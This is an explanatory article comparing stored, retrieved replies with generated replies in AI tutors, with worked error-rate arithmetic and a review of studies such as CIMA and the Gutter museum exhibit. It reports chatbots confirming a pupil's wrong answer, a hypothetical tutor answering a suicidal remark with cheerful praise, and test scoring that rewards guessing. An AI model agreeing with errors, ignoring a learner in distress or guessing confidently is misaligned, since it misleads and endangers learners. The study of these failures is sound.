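# Factual errors and inappropriate output in AI tutors, and the case for retrieved replies

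## How AI tutors produce their replies and how those replies can fail

An AI tutor is a computer program that helps a person learn by exchanging messages with them. The learner asks a question or offers an answer, and the program replies with a hint, a correction, an explanation or a question of its own. Most recent tutors run on a language model, a program that learns from a very large amount of text and writes new text one piece at a time. These tutors write each reply during the conversation, so nobody reads it before the learner does. In an older method, the program chooses from stored replies written by people. Some developers prefer stored replies for safety because a teacher can read them beforehand. The two methods fail in different ways, so whether stored replies are safer depends on what can go wrong with each.

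Intelligent tutoring systems, programs with an explicit model of the subject and hints that people prepared in advance, first appeared in the late 1970s, long before language models. Aleven (2010), in *Rule-Based Cognitive Modeling for Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, reported that about 500,000 students a year in the United States used one family of them, the Cognitive Tutors. Building such systems was laborious, and Aleven cites an estimate of 200 to 300 hours of highly skilled work for each hour of instruction. Aleven, McLaren and colleagues, in *Example-tracing Tutors*, a follow-up to their 2009 article, put the figure at 50 to 100 hours for tutors whose authors demonstrate solutions instead of programming them. They also cite 28 to 40 hours for another tool, ASSISTments, though that count leaves out part of the development work. Tutors that held a conversation were no easier to write,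 and *Ruffle&Riley* (2023) still described the job as complex and labour-intensive. A language model is very attractive by comparison because it will produce a hint for an exercise that no author has seen. *Designing and Evaluating Chain-of-Hints for Scientific Question Answering* (2025) divides the history of automatic hints into rule-based, data-driven and language-model systems, and *Chrysalis* (2025) names Khan Academy's Khanmigo and OpenAI's study mode as commercial tutors of the last kind. According to *Data-Driven Hints in Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2026), language-model hints can compete with human ones if designers engineer them carefully, but some contain misleading information. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) observes that developers moved quickly to the new tutors and calls the evidence for them so far discouraging.

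### One question, four tutors

A pupil solving 3x + 5 = 20 types "Is x = 2?" This example comes from *SafeTutors* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for AI tutors in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The correct value is 5, and substituting 2 into the left-hand side gives 11. Current language models solve far harder problems, so the example is used here to compare how each kind of tutor produces its reply.

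One kind of tutor runs on hand-written rules for solving such equations, such as subtracting 5 from both sides and then dividing by 3. When the pupil enters 2, the program works out every move the rules allow at that point, doesn't find 2 among them, and marks the entry wrong. Some rules deliberately describe mistakes so that the tutor can recognise them and respond specifically. Aleven's example is a tutor for adding fractions, which has a rule for pupils who add the denominators together. The designer of an equation tutor might similarly foresee a pupil who adds 5 instead of subtracting it. Probably nobody foresaw 2, in which case the tutor tells this pupil only that the entry is wrong and, on request, gives the stored hint for the next step.

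A tutor like that usually expects an entry in a box, but our pupil has asked a question in English. Rules can also handle free conversation, though more crudely. The textbook chapter *Chatbots & Dialogue Systems* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes ELIZA, a 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist by spotting keywords and rewording the user's sentence as a reply. When it found no keyword, it used a stock phrase such as "PLEASE GO ON". It probably couldn't have given a much better reply to "Is x = 2?"

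The second design sends a retrieved reply: a whole reply, unchanged, from a stored set, or reply bank. The bank often consists of the tutor's turns in recorded lessons, the same lessons that the developers used to train the program. An earlier draft of the textbook chapter gives two recipes. The program can score every stored reply by its resemblance to the pupil's message and send the one with the highest score. Or it can look for the old message that most resembles the new one and send whatever came next in that conversation. (More recent versions learn from examples which replies go with which conversations.)

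Suppose the bank contains a lesson in which another pupil, working on a different equation, asked "Is x = 4?" If the tutor in that lesson answered "Put your value back in and see whether both sides match", our pupil gets an excellent reply. But if the other pupil was right and the tutor answered "Yes, well done", our pupil gets a reply that a competent person wrote to somebody else's question. *Recent Advances in Deep Learning Based Dialogue Systems* (2021), a survey, notes that retrieved replies are coherent because people wrote them, but that the set is finite and the chosen reply sometimes has little to do with the conversation.

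To generate a reply, a language model takes the conversation so far, predicts the next word, adds it, and repeats this until the reply is complete. The reply doesn't come from a bank, so the pupil may receive a sentence that nobody has written before. Developers usually train the model further on conversations that people have written or rated, to make sensible and safe replies more likely. In an example from Hazra and colleagues, one tutor prompts the pupil to substitute 2 and check, while another replies "No, x = 5" and supplies the full working. A model may also agree with a pupil who is wrong. *EduWild* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a study of chatbots that college teachers set up for their own courses, gives the example of a bot that confirms a wrong derivative.

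In the fourth design, retrieval-augmented generation, the program first searches a trusted source, such as the class textbook, and might find the page on checking solutions. It gives that page to the language model together with the pupil's question, and the model writes a reply word by word, as before. Despite the word "retrieval" in its name, this design differs from a reply bank because the pupil gets newly generated sentences, which may follow the page faithfully or garble it.

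*On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (Shapiro and Lindemann, 2026) describes a tutor at the University of Lethbridge's business school that uses both generated and stored replies. Its conversation mode searches the course texts and generates an explanation with citations. Its quiz mode shows 435 stored questions with stored hints and feedback, and the language model writes nothing. When a conversational answer is poor, the program may have lost track of the conversation, the right passage may be missing, a filter may have removed it, or the model may have misstated a passage that the search found correctly. A better library would not fix the last of these faults. Grounding, which means tying a reply to a given source, lets the developers control the evidence the model sees, but they say it does not make the answer correct. Instructors can check the stored quiz questions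 in advance, but they had not yet done so.

*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes the errors that remain when a model writes its answers from a document. This grounding makes invented details rarer, and most of the answers are correct. Occasionally, though, one includes a date, figure or causal link that the document does not contain, and nothing in the writing marks it as invented. Asking the model to rewrite a faulty answer can introduce new errors.

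### Kinds of failure

A factual error is a statement about the subject being taught that is false in itself. If the tutor tells our pupil that 3 × 2 + 5 makes 13, anyone who can do the sum can see the mistake without reading the rest of the conversation.

An error in context is a reply that is harmless or true alone but false or misleading as an answer to this learner. For example, "That is correct" is harmless alone but false as a reply to "Is x = 2?" when x is not 2. A person who checks a reply bank line by line can remove the factual errors but not the potential errors in context. Macina and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and Challenges in Neural Dialog Tutoring*, tried retrieval in a tutor for Italian phrases because generated text was known to be sometimes false and potentially inappropriate. They found that a retrieved reply was often correct in itself but did not fit the conversation.

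Inappropriate output is a reply that is offensive, dangerous, wrong for the learner's age group, or a poor response to a sensitive message. The notorious case from outside education is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft took offline in 2016, 16 hours after launch, when it began posting racial slurs. In tutoring, the failure can be much harder to notice because the reply may contain no offensive words. For example, our pupil might add "I'm useless and nobody would miss me", and the tutor might reply "Good effort! Now subtract 5 from both sides."

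Some researchers use "unsafe" far more broadly than this. Hazra and colleagues count the reply "No, x = 5" with full working as unsafe, even though every line of it is true, because it leaves the pupil nothing to work out. Only one of their 11 categories of harm is chiefly about false or distorted information, so a high rate of harm on such a test is weak evidence of how often a tutor states falsehoods. Other failures can be much more common than factual errors. Liu and colleagues used a language model, calibrated against human judges, to classify 900 conversations from 2025 and 2026 with 35 chatbots, 30 of them running on Claude models at the time of export. They found incorrect content in 10.1% of the conversations and a skipped step from the teacher's instructions in 53.8%.

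A tutor as a whole is predictable to the extent that the people responsible for it can know in advance what it may say. In a small rule-based algebra tutor, a teacher can read every hint in an evening and find out which mistake triggers each one. If the tutor selects replies from a bank, the teacher can still read them all, but it is much harder to tell which one the program will pick for "Is x = 2?" If the tutor generates its replies, there is no complete list to read. The teacher may get a good answer to the question one day, but a pupil who asks it the next day may get a different one.

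### Why a language model can be fluent and wrong

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

The first concerns the stage of training in which a model learns what text is like. Models seldom misspell, because spelling follows patterns and the training text is full of examples. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if someone's birthday appears once or never in the training text, the model has little or nothing to separate the right date from the 364 others. It has still seen many sentences that state a birthday, so it writes a well-formed sentence with the wrong date. Kalai and colleagues show that this happens even if the training text contains no errors. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once,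 the model should be expected, at the end of this first stage, to invent at least a fifth of the birthdays it gives. A model can also make errors when a pattern exists but it has learned the pattern badly. In each of ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one.

In the second part, Kalai and colleagues explain why later training does not fix the problem. Most of the tests developers use to compare models give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know". A model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know" when it is uncertain, so developers who tune for the score end up tuning for guesses. Kalai and colleagues propose changing the scoring of the main tests so that models are no longer penalized for expressing uncertainty. Their analysis also covers models that search for sources, so it applies to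 retrieval-augmented tutors.

They mention in passing two models that would never state a falsehood. One always answers "I don't know", and the other only repeats an error-free text. The second is very close to a reply bank. It invents nothing because it never composes anything, but for the same reason it cannot answer questions that its text does not cover.

### Why the learner is badly placed to check

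An accountant who asks a language model about accounting will catch many of its mistakes. Our pupil asked "Is x = 2?" because they did not know, and the knowledge they would need to judge the reply is roughly what they came to learn. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) argues that, for student programmers, fluent output can be most persuasive where they know least. It cites a study in which stronger beginners could ignore poor suggestions, while struggling students followed them further off course.

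*AI Knows Best?* (2025) found something similar among people who judged, with an AI's advice, whether tutors' replies were correct. Novices followed the advice more readily than experienced tutors did. This raised the novices' overall accuracy, because the advice was usually right, but they also followed it more often when it was wrong. The participants were assessing tutoring, not receiving it, so the result only suggests how learners would behave. Finding out how often learners notice a tutor's errors would require a direct experiment. Pupils do have an extra reason to accept a tutor's reply, though, because people expect a teacher to be right.

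Students had good reason to expect correct answers from older tutoring software. Gupta, Reddig and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Final Answers* that developers built traditional tutoring systems to be 100% accurate, and they consider a language model working alone a step backwards in some ways. At best, they say, a student notices the mistakes and trusts the tutor less; at worst, the student misses them and builds later work on a misconception.

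How easily a pupil can check a tutor's reply depends on the subject. The pupil with the equation can substitute 2 back in, get 11, and settle the matter without trusting anyone, provided they know to check this way. A pupil who asks why a war began has no such test. Citing the textbook helps partly, but Shapiro and Lindemann note that a tutor can give a valid link and still misread the passage. To spot that, the pupil has to open the book and understand it.

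## What choosing from stored replies guarantees, and what it does not

A teacher can read the stored replies before the lesson but cannot be there when the program picks one for a particular pupil, so the tutor's safety also depends on how the program picks.

### How each program arrives at a reply

Macina and colleagues built their Italian tutor in both versions and wrote out the rule for each. Their generator looks for the text that makes this product as large as possible:

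p(y₁ | a, H, K) × p(y₂ | y₁, a, H, K) × p(y₃ | y₁, y₂, a, H, K) × …

H is the conversation so far. K is the source material, which in this tutor is the vocabulary and grammar rules for the exercise. The letter a stands for the kind of move the tutor should make next, such as a hint or a correction. The y's are the reply's tokens (words or pieces of words) in order. Each p is the model's probability that a token comes next, given everything to the right of the bar, and their product is the probability of the complete reply.

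With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token replies, too many for any program to try. The generator therefore builds its reply from left to right and keeps only the ten most promising beginnings at each step. It always gives the same reply to the same input, unlike many commercial chatbots, which add some randomness. Even so, nobody can list its replies in advance, because a pupil can type anything and each new conversation may lead to a new reply.

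The retriever uses two encoders, which are programs that turn text into vectors (lists of numbers). One converts the conversation into a vector h, and the other converts a candidate reply into a vector r of the same length. This design is called a bi-encoder. In the Italian tutor, both encoders share the same internal settings.

At the start of training, the vectors are no guide to which reply suits which conversation. The developers take a conversation from the recorded lessons, the reply that the tutor really gave, and another reply drawn at random from the collection. They then compute the triplet loss:

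loss = max(0, m + d(h, r⁺) − d(h, r⁻))

Here r⁺ is the vector of the real reply, r⁻ is the vector of the random one, d is the distance between two vectors, and m is a margin that the developers choose. Suppose m is 1. If the real reply is 0.8 from the conversation and the random one is 2.5 away, the sum is −0.7, so the loss is 0 and the encoders don't change. If the random reply is only 1.1 away, the loss is 0.7, and training adjusts the encoders to move the real reply closer to the conversation and the random one farther away. After many adjustments, a conversation should lie near the replies that suit it.

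During a lesson, the program computes h and sends the reply in the bank with the largest inner product h · r. To get an inner product, it multiplies the numbers in matching positions of the two vectors and adds the results, so (1, 2) and (3, 1) give 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5. The program stays fast because it can compute the vectors for the whole bank once and store them. According to *From Knowledge Augmentation to Multi-tasking* (2022), designs that score the conversation together with each stored reply become much slower as the bank grows.

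The inner product can favour a longer vector over a nearer one, so the nearest reply does not always score highest. If h is (1, 1), a reply at (1, 1) scores 2, while a reply at (3, 3) scores 6 and is chosen. More seriously, the retriever's rule, as Macina and colleagues write it, uses only the conversation H, whereas the generator also receives the vocabulary, the grammar rules and the intended kind of move.

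### What follows from a finite bank

Macina and colleagues used their 2,715 training examples as the bank of replies. At a minute per reply, a teacher could read all of them in about 45 hours. That is a lot of work for one teacher, but a publisher or a group of schools could easily pay for it.

Because the program copies each reply whole, pupils can see only replies that are in the bank. If the bank contains no swear words, a pupil cannot provoke the tutor into swearing. If a bad reply gets past the reviewer, someone can delete it, and no pupil will see it again. A developer cannot fix a bad generated reply as easily, because blocking its exact words does not stop the model from making the same mistake in different words.

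These advantages are not limited to tutoring. Shalyminov (2020), in *Data-Efficient Methods for Dialogue Systems*, says that companies widely adopted retrieval because its output is fluent and more predictable. He adds that the output depends on the quality of the stored collection, which also limits what the program can say. Choosing from stored replies gives a very strong guarantee against offensive language, because offensive words are usually easy to see in the text, but a much weaker one against false or misleading replies.

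After a reviewer deletes a reply, the program will answer the pupil's message with whichever remaining reply scores highest. That reply may be better or worse than the deleted one.

### Who wrote the replies, and who checked them

Storing replies in a bank lets a teacher read them all, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone has. The instructors at Lethbridge had not yet checked their stored quiz questions, and a bank taken from training data may never have been reviewed.

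The Italian tutor's replies came from a collection of practice conversations in which people try to put phrases such as "in front of the blue tree" into Italian. Stasaski, Kao and Hearst (2020, *CIMA*) hired online workers to play both students and tutors. The tutors did not need to know Italian. They wrote their replies using the correct answer, some vocabulary and the relevant grammar rules, all of which they were shown. The researchers required workers to have a good record on earlier jobs and checked a subset of each worker's replies by hand.

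One tutor in the collection told a student that "the adjective always follows the noun". This is true of colours, the only adjectives in the exercises, but false for Italian in general, where *bello* and *grande* often come before the noun. A reviewer who knew no more Italian than the tutor would probably approve the reply.

The replies also had weaknesses as teaching. When Macina and colleagues had annotators rate 20 of them, the replies did poorly at giving the student a chance to reflect, explain or take the next step. CIMA's scripted role-play limits how well the dataset reflects real tutoring, according to *Million Tutoring Moves (MTM)* (2026), which introduces a newer dataset.

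This is not an argument against a bank of replies that teachers have written and colleagues have checked, but building one requires much of the writing that made older tutoring systems expensive. Developers who take replies from training data instead get thousands of them at no extra cost, but without the review that was the main reason for having a bank.

### Questions the bank cannot answer

Even if every stored reply is correct, the bank may have nothing suitable for what a pupil asks. Some trade-off between correctness and coverage may be unavoidable. Kalai and colleagues cite proofs that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training text must either produce some invalid output or fail to cover the full range of valid replies.

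How much of that range a reply bank gives up depends on the subject. *I've said it before, and I'll say it again* (Gandhe and Traum, 2010) measured how often utterances in new conversations matched one in a collection of earlier utterances, exactly or approximately. In some domains more than half did, while in others many more were new.

In one well-documented attempt to build a large enough bank, a museum project recorded Pinchas Gutter, a Holocaust survivor, answering questions about his life so that visitors could hold a conversation with the recordings. Museum staff and other experts helped draw up a list of 99 questions for him to answer. For *How Many Utterances Are Needed to Support Time-Offset Interaction?* (2015), Artstein, Leuski and colleagues then had about 120 people talk to the recordings. Of the first 738 things these people said, only 29% matched a question on the list. Another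 42% were questions not on the list, and the rest were remarks such as "thank you".

But Gutter had recorded far more than 99 answers. The first 1,420 clips directly addressed at least 58% of the questions. The researchers then looked for important gaps and recorded another 597 clips, which raised the figure to 95% on new questions. This is encouraging for stored replies, since visitors could ask whatever they liked and a teacher could read about 2,000 replies in 34 hours. The topic was limited to one man's experiences, however. Human operators also picked the clips, so the 95% measures how well the bank covered the questions, and a program choosing from it would do worse.

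### True replies in the wrong place

The retriever always sends the reply with the largest inner product, even if every reply in the bank is useless.

An irrelevant reply may do little harm, because a pupil who asks about an equation and hears about triangles will probably notice that something is wrong. "That is correct" after a wrong answer is much worse, because it looks exactly like what a tutor would say. Replies that confirm or correct an answer are a large part of any useful bank. In the section of CIMA about phrases, tutors labelled 436 of their 2,880 replies as confirmations and 828 as corrections. Some replies have both labels, so roughly four in ten are assessments of what the student has just said. If a reviewer removed them all, the tutor could not tell students whether their answers were right.

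To make sure that no reply could mislead, the reviewer would have to check each one in every situation where the program might send it. With 2,715 replies and 2,715 recorded situations, that makes more than seven million pairs. At one minute per pair, the review would take 14 years of nonstop work and still wouldn't cover situations that nobody had recorded.

The developers of the automatic version of the Gutter exhibit had the same problem. They had 1,726 possible replies and 400 test questions, and judged it impractical to check every combination (Traum, Georgila and colleagues, 2015, *Evaluating Spoken Dialogue Processing for Time-Offset Interaction*). Instead they ran several versions of the program and checked the 3,737 question-reply pairs that came up as likely choices. They judged 1,838 of these appropriate. The rest include many lower-ranked candidates that visitors would never have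 heard, so their share isn't the program's error rate. Tutor developers could do the same, although this covers only the questions in the test.

Encoders may also fail to capture the details on which a tutor's reply depends. "Is x = 2?" and "Is x = 5?" differ by one character, but for the equation 3x + 5 = 20 they need opposite answers. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 widely used encoders on pairs of answers that differed only in a number. For the question "Who owns over 15% of the company?", one answer might mention an investor with a 20% stake and the other an investor with 5%. An encoder passed if it placed the correct answer closer to the question. On average, the encoders passed 54% of the time, while guessing would give 50%.

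These were synthetic sentences about finance, and the best encoder reached 74% on one number format. An encoder trained on algebra lessons might be better at telling 2 from 5, but the retriever would still have to work out which of them solves the equation.

Macina and colleagues' training method probably didn't help their retriever with such cases. When they drew the random reply for the triplet loss, they avoided replies about the same preposition, colour or object, since one of those might have suited the conversation just as well. This was sensible, but it meant the encoders weren't trained to separate a good reply from a misleading one about the same phrase. That may partly explain why the tutor's replies often didn't fit the conversation.

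One remedy is to attach conditions to the replies. Shalyminov describes a chatbot design in which developers write rules that forbid certain actions at certain moments, such as a bank transfer before the customer has confirmed the recipient. A tutor could have a rule that forbids "That is correct" until a separate program has checked the answer. This would work well for equations, where a few lines of code can substitute the student's answer for x and compare the two sides. It would be much harder for an essay on the causes of a war. The developers might have to use a language model to check the essay, and the safety of the stored reply would then depend on that model's judgement.

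### A worked example with invented numbers

The figures in this example are invented, and serve only to show how the different errors add up. Suppose a retriever's choice fits the conversation 80% of the time. Of the replies that fit, 1% contain a factual error. The other 20% of choices don't fit, and a quarter of these mislead the pupil, while the rest are merely odd. The share of turns on which the tutor misleads the pupil is then

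0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.008 + 0.05 = 0.058, or 5.8%.

The retriever misleads the pupil almost twice as often as a hypothetical generator that does so on 3% of turns, even though people wrote all the retriever's replies and 99% of those that fit are free of errors.

Now suppose a teacher spends the 45 hours and removes every factual error from the bank. The figure falls only from 5.8% to 5.0%, because most of the trouble came from true replies in the wrong place. Better choosing would help more. If f is the share of choices that don't fit, the two tutors are equally misleading when

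(1 − f) × 0.01 + f × 0.25 = 0.03,

which gives f = 0.02 / 0.24, or about 8.3%. Below that, the retriever is safer.

The result also depends heavily on how many of the badly chosen replies are misleading. If it is one in ten instead of one in four, the retriever misleads on 2.8% of turns and narrowly beats the generator, although 20% of its choices still don't fit. A researcher comparing the two kinds of tutor therefore has to count replies that mislead in context, because counting false sentences would make this retriever look far better than it is.

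CIMA gives a rough idea of how often people notice a badly chosen reply. While Stasaski and colleagues were collecting the phrase conversations, a program chose stored replies for the students using simple rules based on keywords, the type of message and what the student had already seen. The students marked 4.2% of these replies as not making sense. The true share of bad choices may well have been higher, because the students knew no Italian and could spot nonsense more easily than a plausible falsehood.

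### Letting the program decline

A retrieval tutor can avoid many of these problems by withholding stored replies that match the pupil's message only weakly. The developers can set a threshold, and if the best score falls below it, the tutor asks the pupil to rephrase or passes the message to a person. Kalai and colleagues describe an extreme version, a database of questions and answers combined with a calculator. It answers a fixed set of questions and well-formed sums, says "I don't know" to everything else, and so never invents anything. Such a tutor would be very safe, but it wouldn't help with most of a pupil's messages.

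The Gutter exhibit used a less drastic threshold. In one exchange, the speech recogniser transcribed a visitor's "Have you ever met" as "mermaid", and the program played a clip of Gutter asking the visitor to repeat the question. The visitor reworded it slightly and got a proper answer. Declining to answer the first time delayed the conversation by a few seconds but may have prevented a bizarre reply.

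Traum and colleagues measured the trade-off between avoiding bad answers and losing good ones on their 400 test questions. When the threshold made the program decline 20% of the questions, it gave inappropriate answers to 14% when working from exact transcripts and 16% when working from speech recognition. The other 64 to 66% got good answers. When it declined 30%, bad answers fell to 10 or 11% and good ones to just under 60%. So for every hundred questions, the stricter threshold prevented four or five bad answers and lost five or six good ones.

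The bank held a suitable reply to all 400 questions, so visitors who asked questions it didn't cover would have got fewer answers. The program also used 2015 technology, and a modern one would probably choose better. Even with that technology, adding questions from test users to those from Gutter's recording sessions cut the errors by about a third.

The right threshold depends on how bad a misleading reply is compared with no reply. Kalai and colleagues propose a scoring rule for tests of language models in which a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. Under this rule, answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is greater than t. For example, a school might decide that a misleading reply does nine times as much harm as a good reply does good. Then t is 0.9, and at exactly a 90% chance of being right the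 expected gain is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0. A retriever's score is an inner product, not a probability, so developers would have to review a sample of conversations by hand to learn which scores correspond to a 90% chance of a good reply.

Suppose the invented retriever gets such a threshold. Without it, 80 of every 100 turns would get a fitting reply and 20 a badly chosen one. The threshold stops 12 of the bad choices, but also 18 of the good ones. The retriever now misleads the pupil on 62 × 0.01 + 8 × 0.25 = 2.62 turns out of 100, slightly fewer than the generator's 3. However, it replies to only 70 of those turns, while the generator replies to all 100, so 3.7% of the retriever's replies are misleading, compared with 3% of the generator's.

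Whether this is an improvement depends on what happens to the other 30 turns. If a teacher answers them all well, it clearly is. But in a class of 30 pupils who each send 20 messages during a 45-minute lesson, the teacher would have to answer 180 of the 600 messages, or four a minute. If the pupils only see "Could you put that another way?", some will rephrase and get help, and others will give up. Declining is easiest to defend when a message suggests that the pupil may be in danger, since most teachers would want that pupil to get a pre-written message and an adult's attention anyway.

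A generative tutor can also decline to answer, and a developer could have it pass doubtful questions to the same teacher. A fair comparison would have the generative and retrieval tutors decline equally often, then count the misleading replies among their remaining replies.

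## Direct comparisons of retrieved and generated tutor replies

Nobody seems to have published a comparison that makes both kinds of tutor decline to answer equally often and then counts the remaining misleading replies. The closest experiment with whole conversations is in *Opportunities and Challenges in Neural Dialog Tutoring* (2023), which compared a retriever with several generators. Other researchers have compared stored and generated feedback on single answers, or stored and generated answers to questions about a course. The generators did better in most of these comparisons, but the stored replies were often poor, and the language models are now old.

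### Two collections of lessons

In CIMA, the collection of Italian practice conversations, each exercise shows a picture, such as a cat in front of a blue tree, and asks the student for the Italian phrase describing where the cat is. The phrases combine six prepositions, ten objects and six colours, giving only 360 in total. Macina and colleagues divided the conversations into 2,715 examples for training, 300 for choosing between versions of each model, and 300 for the final test. Each example consists of a conversation up to some point and the human tutor's next reply.

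The second collection, the Teacher-Student Chatroom Corpus (TSCC), is much closer to real teaching. Caines, Yannakoudakis and colleagues (2020, *The Teacher-Student Chatroom Corpus*) hired two qualified teachers to give 102 one-hour English lessons in an online chatroom. Their eight students were aged 12 to 40 and had intermediate English or better. The teachers planned the lessons themselves, so the conversations cover many topics. On average, 68 messages come before each teacher's reply, compared with fewer than five in CIMA.

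In one TSCC lesson, a student looking for ways to describe 23% suggests "just less than a quarter". The teacher asks for a single word beginning with "u" and, when the student can't think of it, supplies "just under a quarter". The clue is excellent teaching at that moment but would be useless in almost any other conversation, so adding it to a retriever's bank of replies would help very little.

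The best generator overall was BART-base, a language model that Facebook researchers released in 2019. Macina and colleagues also tried a larger BART, a version with control markers that steer its replies towards the wording of the source material, and DialoGPT, which was trained on Reddit conversations. They trained all of these further on the tutors' replies. The retriever's encoders came from a model about the same size as BART-base, so its poor results weren't due to using a much smaller model.

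### How the replies scored

Macina and colleagues scored the replies automatically with several measures, two of which compare the program's reply with what the human tutor wrote at the same point. One counts shared words, and the other, BERTScore, uses a language model to estimate how similar the meanings are. Both give lower scores to good replies that differ from the tutor's, which is a serious weakness because good replies often differ. Stasaski and colleagues had three people answer each student message in CIMA, and all three chose the same kind of reply in only 212 of 1,174 cases.

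Another measure, Q², compares the reply with the source material. A program turns parts of the reply into questions, answers them from the source, and checks whether those answers match the reply. If the tutor tells a student that "blue" is "blu", the program might generate the question "What is 'blue' in Italian?" and look for the answer in the vocabulary list. A score of 1 means complete agreement.

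The last measure is how well the replies match the intended teaching moves. In CIMA, a tutor can give a hint, ask a question, correct a mistake, confirm an answer or do something else. A program labels each reply with a move, and the score is 100 if every label matches the intended move.

On CIMA, the replies scored as follows:

| Tutor | Words shared with the human reply (%) | Similarity of meaning | Consistency with the source | Intended teaching move |
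|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | 23.9 | 0.690 | 0.344 | 43.1 |
| BART-base | 42.5 | 0.726 | 0.680 | 81.0 |
| BART-large | 38.7 | 0.715 | 0.673 | 70.1 |
| BART-base with control markers | 42.5 | 0.702 | 0.673 | 63.0 |
| Human tutors | – | – | – | 78.3 |

The retriever did worst on every measure in the table, partly because the programs had different information. The retriever saw only the conversation and had to guess the intended move, so its score of 43.1 against 81.0 doesn't mean it was bad at carrying out a move. Human tutors seldom agreed on a move, so any program that has to guess will often choose a different one from the one intended.

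BART-base also outscored the human tutors on this measure, but probably not because it taught better. The program that labelled the moves was also a BART-base model, and formulaic replies may have been easier for it to label than human ones.

The vocabulary and grammar rules, which the retriever also lacked, gave the generators a large advantage in consistency. Macina and colleagues trained another BART-base without this material, and its score fell from 0.680 to 0.571. About a third of the gap between the retriever and the generator therefore disappears when neither has the source. (The generator still received the intended move, so even this comparison is slightly unfair.)

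The retriever's score of 0.344 also doesn't mean that two-thirds of its replies were false, because a correct reply can fail the check if it doesn't fit the exercise. A stored reply about the word for "dog", for example, will fail if the exercise is about a tree. Giving such a reply is still a real fault in a tutor.

Macina and colleagues also tested whether BART-base could teach a preposition that they had removed from its training examples. Given the vocabulary and rules, it averaged 0.570 for consistency, compared with 0.644 when the training examples included the preposition. They didn't run this test on the retriever, but it would presumably have no reply to send about a preposition like "behind" if nobody had written one.

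On TSCC, all the programs did badly. BART-base shared 18.6% of its words with the teacher's reply, and the retriever shared 8.8%. There was no source material to check the replies against, so these scores don't measure how many were true. The low scores suggest that neither method was ready for an open-ended lesson in 2023.

Stored replies compared more favorably with generated ones in an earlier test on CIMA. In 2020, Stasaski and colleagues compared hand-written templates, selected by simple rules, with a small neural network that generated replies. The templates scored slightly higher on shared words, at 0.34 against 0.31, while the network scored higher on similarity of meaning, at 0.53 against 0.45. As in the later experiment, a high score meant that a reply resembled a human tutor's, which is weak evidence that it was true or helpful.

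### What the human judges found

Macina and colleagues found that two of their automatic measures barely agreed with human ratings of correctness. The correlation was 0.06 for word overlap and 0.15 for BERTScore, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The human ratings therefore deserve more weight than most of the figures in the table.

Four annotators, one of whom spoke advanced Italian, rated replies from the retriever and three versions of BART-base. They labelled 60 examples, 20 of which more than one of them labelled, on a three-point scale from "disagree" to "completely agree". They rated all four systems about as highly as the human-written replies for correctness. They rated the BART versions well but the retriever poorly for coherence, meaning that a reply follows naturally from the conversation and doesn't contradict it.

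The retriever's good rating for correctness largely reflects the work of the people who wrote its bank of replies. The tutor itself only chose among those replies, and the annotators disliked its choices. The correctness ratings may also be too high, because annotators who knew little Italian could easily have missed errors.

Macina and colleagues then tested a generator, a version of BART-base that chose its own teaching move, in something closer to a real lesson. They took 20 conversations from the CIMA test set and asked two expert speakers of Italian to reword the student's messages, sometimes adding mistakes, and to classify any errors in the tutor's replies. The experts found errors of understanding, such as wrong translations and wrong assessments of answers, in 45% of the conversations, and teaching errors, such as giving away the solution, in 10%.

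In one conversation, the student had to translate "is in front of the blue tree" and wrote "e di fronte all'albero blu", which the experts marked as correct. The tutor replied "Almost, tree is all'albero. Please try again.", although the student had already written "all'albero". A beginner who trusts the tutor will look for a mistake that doesn't exist, and may well replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

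The generator's input included the full Italian phrase that the student was supposed to produce, so a few lines of ordinary code could have detected that the student's phrase matched it. The example therefore counts against generated replies, but it also shows that a generator can send a student a reply that would suit a different student, an error that seems typical of retrieval. Another generated reply was false. When a student asked whether to begin the sentence with the preposition, the tutor answered that the preposition for "purple" is "viola".

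Nine of the twenty conversations contained errors of understanding, but with a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between a quarter and two-thirds. The experts were also probing for weaknesses, so their messages weren't typical of what learners write.

The retriever had no such trial, so its error rate is unknown. It could be above or below 45% of conversations, though the retriever's poor coherence ratings suggest it would be above. Macina and colleagues also didn't measure inappropriate output from any of the programs. They tried retrieval because they hoped it would be safer, but their experiment can't show whether it was, so citing it as evidence that retrieved replies are safer is a mistake.

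The 45% figure is also very weak evidence about tutors that run on current models, because BART-base is tiny by comparison and no developer would choose it for a new tutor. But a developer today could also replace the retriever's encoders with much better ones.

### Teachers' stored feedback in mathematics

The Italian retriever had to search replies about every exercise in the collection. Retrieval is far easier when the program searches only replies to the exercise the pupil is doing. The tutoring platform ASSISTments uses this kind of retriever to help teachers comment on written answers in mathematics. The program finds the old answer to the same problem that is most similar to the new one, and suggests the comment a teacher wrote on that old answer.

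*Automated Feedback in Math Education* (Baral, Luo and colleagues, 2024) compared this method with two generators. For each of 50 problems, the retriever's bank held 80 answers with teachers' comments. One generator was Mistral 7B, a small open model that the researchers trained on the same data. The other, GPT-4 Turbo, had no special training. It received the problem, the pupil's answer and a marking scheme, with instructions to write fewer than 50 words and not to reveal the solution.

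Two of the paper's co-authors, who had teaching experience and knew little or nothing about the models, rated the feedback on 100 new answers. Their definition of accuracy is useful here because it covers errors in context. A vague comment such as "Correct Answer!" counted as accurate only if the pupil's answer was correct.

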